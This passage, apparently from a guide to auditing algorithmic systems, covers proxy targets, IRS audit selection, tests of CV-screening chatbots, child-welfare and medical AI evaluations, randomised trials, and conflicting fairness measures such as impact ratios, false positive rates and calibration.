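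Both results are possible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach care even with insurance, and that distrust or biased treatment by doctors may also play a part. Their data cannot separate these causes. Whatever the cause, an accurate prediction of cost would underestimate Black patients' needs.

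To measure the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their target. They used two-thirds of the patients for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Target variable | Black patients in the top group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
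| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. With the new target, the hospital would have found more of its sickest patients and fewer of its most expensive ones.

A bigger increase, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. It shows the size of the bias, and none of the retrained models produced an increase close to it. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) wrongly attributes this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

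Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new target that combined health and cost, this excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

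These findings depend partly on which purpose the auditor accepts. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score against its stated goal of identifying patients with complex health needs, but they acknowledge that the programme also aimed to reduce costs. Even for that aim, total cost was a questionable target, and avoidable costs would have been a closer match. Programmes like this one save money mainly by preventing emergencies, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up.

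The study's count of conditions is also a proxy for health. People who see doctors less often may have fewer diagnoses, so the count could understate how ill Black patients were. The blood tests and blood-pressure readings partly address this. A larger gap is that the study did not test whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, although the hospitals' method of selection depends on this being true.

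### What should a tax authority look for?

The health score did not meet a goal its owners had stated. At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a disparity arose largely because the selection system served an objective the agency appears to have chosen.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 tax audits, in which the IRS checks whether a taxpayer's return is correct. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, and checked their assumptions against records in which people had stated their own race.

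The disparity arose mainly among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. By the researchers' lower estimate of the gap, the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of others. It selected most of these returns automatically, without using race.

A system that selects tax returns for audit can rank them by the likelihood that the taxpayer has under-reported or by the expected amount of tax at stake. If one return has a 90 percent chance of hiding $1,000 of tax and another has a 30 percent chance of hiding $20,000, ranking by likelihood selects the first, although its expected value is only $900, compared with $6,000 for the second. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) found that moving from likelihood to expected amount increased revenue and shifted audits substantially towards people with high incomes.

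It is less clear whether this choice also explains the racial disparity. An earlier version of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* linked higher audit rates for Black taxpayers to minimising the "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing to correct. A system with that aim puts the likelihood of an error ahead of its size. In the 2024 version, however, Elzayn and colleagues concluded that the choice between predicting the likelihood of wrongly claimed credits and predicting their dollar value did not drive the disparity they observed.

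The kind of under-reporting the IRS looked for mattered much more. Its main programme for auditing these claimants targeted excess claims for refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The IRS could instead have tried to find the most unpaid tax overall, including tax on hidden business income.

To compare these objectives, the researchers used the results of IRS audits of randomly selected people. Ordinary audits would not have worked, because they reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to check. The researchers ranked the returns by each objective and selected the top 1.45 percent, which matched the IRS's actual audit rate for claimants of the credit. They did this once with a model's predictions and once with the true amounts, which showed what a perfect model would choose.

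| Basis for selecting claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual system | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Total unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total unpaid tax, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The disparity reverses because the two objectives lead to audits of different people. The people who owe the most unpaid tax hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim appear on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns, compared with 16 percent of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that marriage rates contribute, since the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if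 they help support the child.

The objective explains only part of the gap. Even a perfect search for wrongly claimed credits would produce a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was nearly 2. Prediction errors may explain some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check claims, and the birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father.

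The IRS keeps the details of its selection system confidential, so Elzayn and colleagues could not publish its design. To support their account of its objective, they cited a public government report on the programme's goal and showed that their simulated search for wrongly claimed credits closely reproduced the actual disparity. This is good evidence of the system's objective, but it does not establish why the IRS preferred it. Congress did not require it, although the White House budget office had listed three refundable credits as high priorities for reducing improper payments. Cost may also have been a reason. Checking a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with about $23 for any other claimant. If the IRS had pursued total unpaid tax and kept the number of audits the same, its costs for auditing claimants would have risen almost tenfold, but the extra tax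 it detected would have been worth far more than the added cost.

### Should auditors question the purpose?

If an auditor accepted "catch wrongly claimed credits" as the purpose of the IRS system, much of the racial disparity would look like the system working as intended. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen its objective may "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this risk bias laundering. A political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, the system passes its tests, and the public then sees the choice with an auditor's approval. They want audits of important systems to establish who set the objective, which alternatives they considered, what would happen without AI, who is harmed by errors and who can challenge a decision.

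Ragnedda and Ruiu use the health score as their main example, but it gives their argument only limited support. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias without rejecting the owners' purpose, because the score failed the owners' stated goal. An auditor who accepts the purpose can still expose a bad proxy. The tax study supports their argument better, because pursuing the credits was a plausible goal for a tax authority.

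The usual reply is that choosing policy is not the auditor's job. Legislators answer to voters and boards to shareholders, but nobody holds an auditor accountable for failing a lawful system because she dislikes its aim. She also gives up the agreed standard that separates a finding from an opinion. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept that auditors should not replace legislators, regulators or courts. They argue that an objective is a policy choice whether or not anyone examines it, and that auditors can make that choice visible without choosing the objective themselves.

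In practice, the boundary is hard to maintain. Galdon Clavell acknowledges that audits do not prompt anyone to ask whether a system should exist, because they start with an existing system. Yet her checklist covers whether the owner compared AI with other options and justified its use. Jacobs and Wallach include consequences in their definition of validity, and argue that people should not use a measurement if doing so would compromise values they want to uphold. An auditor who adopts their full definition has to judge values, but one who leaves out consequential validity can still learn a great deal from the other six kinds.

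An auditor can inform the choice of a system's objective without making that choice. Elzayn and colleagues, for example, calculated how each objective would affect racial disparity, detected tax and costs. They recommended that policymakers consider a change, but their figures are just as useful to someone who disagrees with them. An auditor can likewise test a system against its stated purpose, name whoever chose that purpose, check that it is lawful, and show how the results would differ under a realistic alternative. The choice of alternatives can itself influence policy, so the auditor should take them from options the owner considered and rejected, or from proposals by people the system affects.

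## How are a system's results tested against that purpose?

An auditor with a written criterion can test a system against it in six common ways. From weakest to strongest, they are repeating the same input, checking accuracy on records held back from training, checking accuracy at the cut-off the system uses, trying the system on a new place or population, monitoring it in use, and running a randomised trial. The stronger tests come closer to testing the original purpose but cost more and take longer. Auditors usually begin with the cheaper ones, because a system that fails them may not need an expensive test.

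### Repeatability

To test repeatability, an auditor gives a system the same input several times and compares the outputs. The bank's loan model would return the same score for the same applicant every time. Systems that use a language model often give different outputs, because the model generates text with some randomness.

For its July 2026 investigation *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested Manatal and Talenteria, two recruitment platforms that score how well a CV matches a job. Two of its staff wrote CVs, one for a legal officer job and one for a technologist job. They created ten identical adverts for each job and sent the same CV to all ten. Talenteria gave the legal officer's CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal's scores varied less, and it gave the technologist's CV a 28 percent match in eight cases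 out of ten. When the legal officer repeated the same scripted answers in Talenteria's video interviews with an AI interviewer, the scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

Differences of this size matter when an employer sets a cut-off. Privacy International told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the identical legal officers scored below 6, but the platform left them uncategorised. It also rejected two technologists who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Auditors therefore need to check the platform's decisions as well as its scores.

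Talenteria (2026) replied, fairly, that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. Privacy International did not ask any recruiters to rate the CVs, so its tests cannot show whether the software is more or less consistent than people. The tests do show that chance can decide a real application, but with only two candidates, they cannot show how often this happens.

Because a program that gave every CV the same score would also be perfectly consistent, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between candidates with the variation between repeated scores of the same candidate. In simplified form:

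intraclass correlation = variance between candidates / (variance between candidates + variance between repeats)

If candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and repeated scores of one candidate have a standard deviation of 5, the result is 100/125, or 0.8. If both standard deviations are 1 point, repeated scores vary less, but the result is only 0.5 because the differences between candidates are no larger than the noise.

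Webster (2026), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, calculated this for 13 versions of eight free AI chatbots, which rated CVs from 1 to 100. Ten versions reached 0.75 or more, which researchers usually consider good. The fast version of xAI's Grok scored only 0.083, although its ratings of some identical CVs barely differed. Webster describes this as instability, but the score may be low partly because Grok gave most candidates similar ratings.

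### Accuracy on held-back records

Developers normally set aside some of their records before training. The bank might train its model on 8,000 of its 10,000 past loans, then compare the model's estimates with what happened to the other 2,000. Testing on the training records would overstate the model's accuracy, since a model can partly memorise them.

The test is also invalid if the training and test records overlap or if information about the outcome leaks into training. Auditors call this contamination. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a third-party audit in which researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found contaminated training data in a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina.

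Developers often summarise the results as the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted got a higher score from the model than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. If the bank doubled every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but an applicant with a true risk of 6 percent would appear to have a risk of 12 percent, and the bank would refuse her. An auditor therefore also checks calibration, for example by testing whether about 12 percent of borrowers with scores near 0.12 defaulted.

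Held-back records share the flaws of the training records. The bank's 2,000 loans exclude everyone it refused, and they use the same definition of default as the training records. The hospital score that predicted cost would have passed a test on held-back records, even though it failed to identify the sickest patients.

### Testing CV screeners without outcomes

Employers rarely learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed, so auditors of hiring tools often have no outcomes to test the tools' results against. They can instead create test cases where the right answer is clear.

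Webster took three CVs, for a finance manager, a human resources (HR) manager and a call-centre manager at a bank, and matched each to a suitable type of job. The chatbots then rated every CV against every job. For the HR job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the HR manager 83, the call-centre manager 61 and the finance manager 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89.

Webster also wrote two CVs for a finance director's job, both describing careers in the service industry with no relevant experience. One was well written, and the other contained finance terms in nonsensical places, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave the first CV 15 and the second 92. The slow version of Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, gave them 10 and 89.5. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rated both CVs low.

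In an earlier experiment, Webster changed the names on the CVs to suggest different races and genders. On two of the three CVs, Grok's average rating for each group was the same as for a CV without a name. These equal ratings don't show that Grok judged applicants fairly, because a tool that rates nearly every applicant at about 92 will treat groups alike without judging anyone's qualifications. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and recommends testing for competence alongside bias.

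The study used a handful of CVs and consumer chatbots from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about current recruitment products. Its tests are also easy enough that failing them is strong evidence against a tool, but passing them shows only that the tool can spot an obvious mismatch.

For a harder test, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, collected 186 job adverts and had language models write a CV that met each job's basic requirements. They then added or removed one, two or three relevant qualifications to create pairs in which one CV was clearly better. The models they tested could choose a candidate or decline to choose. When the CVs differed by three qualifications, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one at least 98 percent of the time. When they differed by one, GPT-5 picked the better one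 in 83 to 90 percent of pairs and Claude in 87 to 93 percent, depending on which model had written the CVs. Most errors were refusals to choose. Accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points when the researchers started from real CVs, so constructed cases can make a screener look better than it is.

A system can also be accurate without being consistent, or the reverse. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that language models that ranked candidates relatively well could still change their decisions when only the presentation of a CV changed. Simple word-matching programs changed their decisions in only 4 to 5 percent of cases, but the paper warns against treating them as better screeners.

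Word matching may also explain why, in Privacy International's tests, both platforms scored CVs written by ChatGPT higher than human ones, even though one of the ChatGPT CVs had a placeholder where the candidate's degree should have been. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), staff had given ChatGPT the entire job advert, while their own CVs were bare lists of education and work experience. The tests therefore cannot show whether the platforms favour AI writing or the advert's vocabulary. The largest gap the group reported, 3.67 points on Talenteria, also exaggerates the difference, because it compares the best score for an AI-written CV with the worst for a human one.

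### A child-welfare model at its operating point

The AUC summarises a model's performance across every possible cut-off, but a deployed system uses one. An auditor needs to know the share of real cases the system flags at that cut-off (the detection rate) and the share of its flags that are correct (the precision). *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting a life-threatening reaction to infection, recommends reporting both alongside the AUC.

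Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a system where this mattered, a national model for predicting risks to children in an unnamed Latin American country. Their organisation, Eticas, audited it in 2019 and 2020. The institution that had funded the system prompted this second-party audit. The full report is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

The model used 280 variables from seven government sources, including education and criminal records, to score 3.9 million children. Its purpose was to find children whose rights were at risk and who needed support. Each month, local childhood offices in the pilot areas received a list of children to prioritise, and the system suggested an alert for those in the top 5 percent of estimated risk.

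The developers had tried five target variables. They chose entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict it better than the other four. The auditors objected that this was not the target closest to the system's purpose. A child may suffer serious harm and never enter such a programme because the programme is full, a judge decides against placement, or nobody reports the case. The model therefore directed staff to children who resembled the agency's past cases and could miss the kinds of children the agency had always overlooked.

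The developers reported an AUC of 0.94. But the auditors found that, at the cut-off for alerts, the system detected 73 percent of the children whom the authorities separated from their families and missed about one in four. Staff who heard that the model was "94 percent accurate" might wrongly be reassured when it raised no alert.

Separation was also rare, at about 3 in every 1,000 children. The table shows what the published figures imply for 100,000 children, assuming that the 73 percent detection rate applies when the system flags exactly 5 percent of them.

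| | Separated from family | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 4 percent of the alerts are correct. That is far better than chance, since a random list of 5,000 children would include about 15 who were later separated. Whether it is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. Offering support to 23 families to reach one such child may be worthwhile, but investigating 23 families for abuse would do much more harm. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the system in the table is correct for about 95.1 percent of children, while a system that never raised an alert would be correct for about 99.7 percent.

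The AUC compares one separated child with one other child, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are therefore not quite right to say that the rarity of separation inflated it, and an AUC of 0.94 is compatible with everything in the table. The problem is that so few children are separated that even a low false alarm rate, here 4.8 percent, produces thousands of false alarms.

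The auditors also compared predictions across groups. The model rated citizen children as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children lack a national identification number and so are probably missing from the records, although they may well face greater risks. Indigenous children received higher risk predictions than others, even though the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high risk. Predicted risk was also higher for children whose parents had less education and for those in areas with lower average incomes, and the auditors concluded that the model in practice detected poverty.

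These comparisons do not prove that the model made more mistakes about some groups, because the authorities may have separated poor children more often. But if poverty influenced the authorities' past decisions, a model that predicted them accurately would repeat that influence. The auditors recommended measuring the model's effectiveness separately for each group, which would show whose cases it misses.

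The auditors also found that some rare facts had a large effect on the score. For example, the records noted substance abuse by the mother for only 0.3 percent of children, too few for a reliable estimate of its effect. They recommended removing such facts from the model and writing explicit rules for those cases.

### New places and populations

The developers of the child-welfare model excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the system still scored these children every month. The 0.94 and the 73 percent don't measure how well it scored them. An auditor can find such gaps by comparing the rules for selecting training records with the list of people the system scores.

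A similar problem arises when an organisation buys a model developed elsewhere. Hundreds of US hospitals use the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but precision was low, staff would have faced many alerts, and performance varied considerably between institutions. The study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

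A hospital can test a model in "silent" mode, in which it calculates scores without showing them to staff. Staff then cannot react to the alerts and so change the outcomes the model is meant to predict. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* used scores from a silent period.

The auditor must also decide whether to count patients or individual predictions. The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 288 scores for a patient who stays three days. If only one score crosses the cut-off, the system has detected that patient, even though the other 287 scores were too low to trigger an alert. The detection rate for patients can therefore be much higher than the rate for individual predictions. Timing matters too, since an alert is of little use after doctors have recognised the illness.

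Some systems perform well in new places. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated one on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and its performance held up in all five services despite differences in their patients and methods. It would also have recalled more women for further tests, 6.5 percent compared with 5.5 percent. These results make success in another service more likely, but they do not show what radiologists would do with the system's advice.

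### Monitoring after deployment

Test results apply to the version of the system that the auditor examined. Talenteria told Privacy International that it releases a new version about once a month. Since the group's tests in early 2026, the company had replaced its language models, changed how it scores CVs and allowed recruiters to override the score. The results may not apply to its current product, but favourable results would have gone out of date just as quickly.

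The people a system scores can also change. An auditor can distinguish this from a change in the system by rerunning a fixed set of test cases after every release. If the scores for those cases change, the system has changed. If they stay the same but the average score of new applicants shifts, the applicants have probably changed.

Scores can drift even without an announced update. Webster submitted the same CVs in three rounds and found significant shifts in 13 of 39 combinations of chatbot and job, where chance alone would produce about two. A fixed set of cases can also become less useful if it ends up in a later model's training data. Castleman and colleagues avoid this by generating new CVs from current job adverts.

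Evidence about real outcomes takes longer to arrive. The bank has to wait two years to learn whether a borrower has missed three payments. In the meantime, it can track the share of applicants it approves, the number of missing values and how often loan officers overrule the model. The bank can use these figures to detect a sudden change, but not to judge whether its decisions are good.

The bank can learn about the applicants its model would refuse by approving a small random sample of them. With the costs assumed earlier for defaults and lost customers, lending to an applicant with a score of 0.12 has an expected loss of $1,080, compared with $880 for refusing her. Approving 100 such applicants would cost the bank about $20,000 more than refusing them if its scores are right. If only five of them defaulted instead of the expected 12, the bank would have good reason to think that it had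 been turning away reliable borrowers.

Few organisations collect this kind of evidence. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that developers have no incentive to record what happens to the people their systems score, and that the organisations using the systems often lack the means to do so. When this evidence is missing, the auditor's main finding may be that nobody can tell whether the system achieves its purpose.

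Monitoring also struggles to establish causes, because the default rate depends on the economy as well as on the model.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial randomly assigns cases to be handled with or without the system. With enough cases, the two groups are similar in everything else, so a clear difference in outcomes is probably caused by using the system.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of one of the largest such trials of AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other group, AI assigned the X-rays to one reader or two and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

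The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which come to light between screenings or within two years of the last one. If AI helped radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. The researchers did not just count the cancers that each group's screening found, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding more of those is not necessarily a benefit.

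There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12 percent difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.41), and the data were compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more. Although the trial included many women, there were only roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it.

The trial still met its main goal, which was to show that AI was "non-inferior", meaning not much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 percent higher than the control group's, and the worst plausible result was 18 percent higher. The trial is therefore evidence that AI can be used without a serious loss of safety, but it does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

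Other results were more clearly favourable. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it (*p* = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. The improvement in detection appeared for invasive cancers but not for those that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue, which makes it less likely that the higher rate came partly from finding more harmless cancers.

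The results took time to become clear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening with AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

The trial tested AI and radiologists working together in Sweden, so it does not show that AI could replace the radiologists or that the same arrangement would work elsewhere. Interval cancers are also a proxy, though a good one, for deaths from breast cancer, which screening is ultimately meant to prevent.

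Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a child-protection score in the same way. They studied a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, a target much like the one in the Latin American system, and gave each child a score from 1 to 20. The teams could see the score only for a random selection of households.

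The trial followed 4,681 children and used hospital records to measure harm, so its results did not depend on the agency's own decisions. Children whose teams could see the score went on to do better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (*p* = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, but this result was less certain (*p* = 0.068). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, so the index result warrants some caution.

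The social workers carried out about as many investigations as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from their meetings suggest that they were freer to discuss the current report because the score summarised the family's history. Tests of the model alone could not have revealed this effect, because it arose from how people used the model.

The Colorado model had an AUC of 0.76, well below the Latin American model's 0.94, but there is better evidence that it helped children. The Latin American model may have helped them too, but a ranking score such as AUC can't show that. In the trial, harm appeared to decrease most among disadvantaged children, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the sample included only about 170 Black children.

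## How is bias in the results measured?

A system can achieve its purpose overall and still serve some groups badly, so auditors also compare its results between groups. A selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, and an auditor can calculate it as soon as the system has made its decisions. An error rate is how often the system is wrong about a group, and to calculate it the auditor also needs to know what happened to people afterwards.

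### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, such as a loan or a job interview. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose an employer's software recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, so group B's impact ratio is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67.

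The US four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that puts a group at a disadvantage. The gap should also be too large to blame on chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the usual test:

*z* = (*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ) / √[ *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*ₐ + 1/*n*ᵦ) ]

Here *s* is each group's selection rate, *n* is its number of applicants and *p̂* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. In the example, *p̂* is 0.5 and *z* is 0.20/0.071, or about 2.8. A value of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant, so group B's result fails both tests.

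The two tests can give conflicting results. If the software recommends 12 of 20 applicants from group A and 8 of 20 from group B, the ratio is still 0.67, but *z* is only 1.3 and chance could easily explain the gap. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 60 and 57 percent, *z* is 4.3. That gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but the ratio is 0.95 and few people would call the gap serious.

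Whether a system passes the rule also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a bank approves 98 percent of applicants in group A and 90 percent in group B, the impact ratio is 0.92, which easily passes. But the bank refuses 2 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B, so applicants in group B are five times as likely to be turned down, which an auditor would miss by reporting only the ratio of approvals.

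The rule's legal basis in the United States is now in doubt. The law firm NT Lakis explains in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* that the rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026, Department of Justice lawyers concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged employers to take race into account. The federal personnel agency, OPM, then removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC also planned to rescind much of its version, and according to the National Law Review, its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. The ratio is still useful as a measurement where it has no legal force. PwC, for example, used the 0.8 threshold in its study of Dutch student grants.

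### Comparing errors between groups

An auditor compares each group's predictions with its actual outcomes to check whether the decisions were right, which equal selection rates do not show. For the bank's loan model, a "positive" is an applicant the model flags as likely to default.

| Measure | Calculation | What it means for a borrower |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Reliable borrowers flagged ÷ all reliable borrowers | The chance that the model flags someone who would repay |
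| False negative rate | Defaulters not flagged ÷ all defaulters | The chance that the model misses someone who will default |
| Precision | Defaulters flagged ÷ everyone flagged | The chance that a flagged person really will default |
| Calibration | Default rate among people with a given score, compared with that score | Whether a score of 0.12 means a 12 percent risk for members of every group |

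The false negative rate is 100 percent minus the detection rate. Statisticians also call precision the positive predictive value (PPV).

### The audit of Robot Laura

Robot Laura is an AI system that warns hospital staff in Brazil when a patient may be deteriorating. It uses the patient's last five sets of vital signs from a 24-hour period, including blood pressure and oxygen saturation. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits.

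The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit from Eticas, which published it in 2021 as *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica*. The developer took part voluntarily, according to the bank's blog. The developer also supplied the data, 2,874 records from one hospital in the south of the country, so the auditors did not choose the sample.

The developers trained the model to predict death in hospital and designed it to flag too many patients rather than too few. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that it flagged 31.2 percent of men, of whom 17.4 percent died, and 26.2 percent of women, of whom 12.3 percent died. This design kept false negatives to 5 or 6 percent but produced many false alarms.

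From these figures, precision, the share of flagged patients who died, could have been at most 56 percent for men and 47 percent for women. It would have reached those limits only if the system had flagged every patient who died. In that case, the false positive rates would have been almost equal, at about 17 percent for men and 16 percent for women. The system could therefore have been about equally likely to flag men and women who survived, and its alerts would still have been less reliable for women, mainly because fewer women died.

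The gap was much wider among patients aged 18 to 39, for whom precision was 67.9 percent for men and 39.3 percent for women. The auditors divided each figure by a reference value, which works out at about 50 percent, and accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. The ratio was 1.35 for young men and 0.78 for young women, so both fell outside the range. The system also missed more of the women who were in danger. The false negative rate was 1.43 times the reference value for women aged 18 to 39 and 1.32 times for those aged 40 to 59.

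Young women therefore had less reliable alerts and more missed emergencies. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of the women in danger but usually add false alarms, so a different cut-off would not solve both problems. The auditors recommended telling staff that the system underestimates risk for younger women, recalibrating it near the cut-off, and then rechecking precision and false negatives.

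The size of these gaps is uncertain because Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not give the number of patients in each group or a margin of error. The death rates imply between 350 and 500 deaths in the whole sample, and probably only a small share were women under 40, so a few cases may have shifted the percentages considerably.

### Why the measures conflict

Robot Laura's results reflect a general problem. When an outcome is more common in one group than in another (the groups have different base rates), a system normally cannot have the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate for both.

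Suppose a share *p* of a group of *N* borrowers will default. The model correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a precision of 0.8, for example, there is one false flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false flags. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* borrowers who will repay gives the false positive rate:

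FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If precision and the false negative rate are the same for both groups, only *p* can differ on the right-hand side, so the false positive rates must differ whenever *p* does. In the following table, each group has 2,000 borrowers, a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.3. The base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
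|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who will default | 1,000 | 400 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 700 | 280 |
| All borrowers the model flags | 875 | 350 |
| Reliable borrowers the model flags | 175 | 70 |
| All reliable borrowers | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, even though flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups and the model misses the same share of defaulters in each. A better model would not remove this disparity. With a precision of 0.95, the false positive rates would fall to about 3.7 percent in group A and 0.9 percent in group B, but group A's rate would still be four times as high.

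The bank can make the false positive rates equal only by giving up something else. It could flag more people in group B until its false positive rate rose to 17.5 percent. If the model still missed 30 percent of defaulters, precision in group B would fall to 50 percent, meaning half of the people it flagged would have repaid their loans. Or the bank could flag fewer people in group A until its false positive rate fell to 4.4 percent. If precision stayed at 80 percent, the model would then miss 82.5 percent of group A's defaulters.

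The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model never flags a reliable borrower. Auditors rarely find either condition, but the conflict may not matter much when the base rates are close.

### Choosing between the measures

This conflict became widely known in 2016 through a dispute about a US tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company behind the tool replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups, both claims could be true of the same results.

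Some argue that calibration and precision should come first because a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If 0.12 means a 12 percent risk for one group and 6 percent for another, a loan officer who treats equal scores equally will turn away safe borrowers from the second group. This is a strong reason to check calibration, but a calibrated system can still be unfair. A bank could ignore everything it knows about individuals in group A and give each of them the group's average risk. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but every reliable borrower in the group would get too high a risk score because of the others' defaults.

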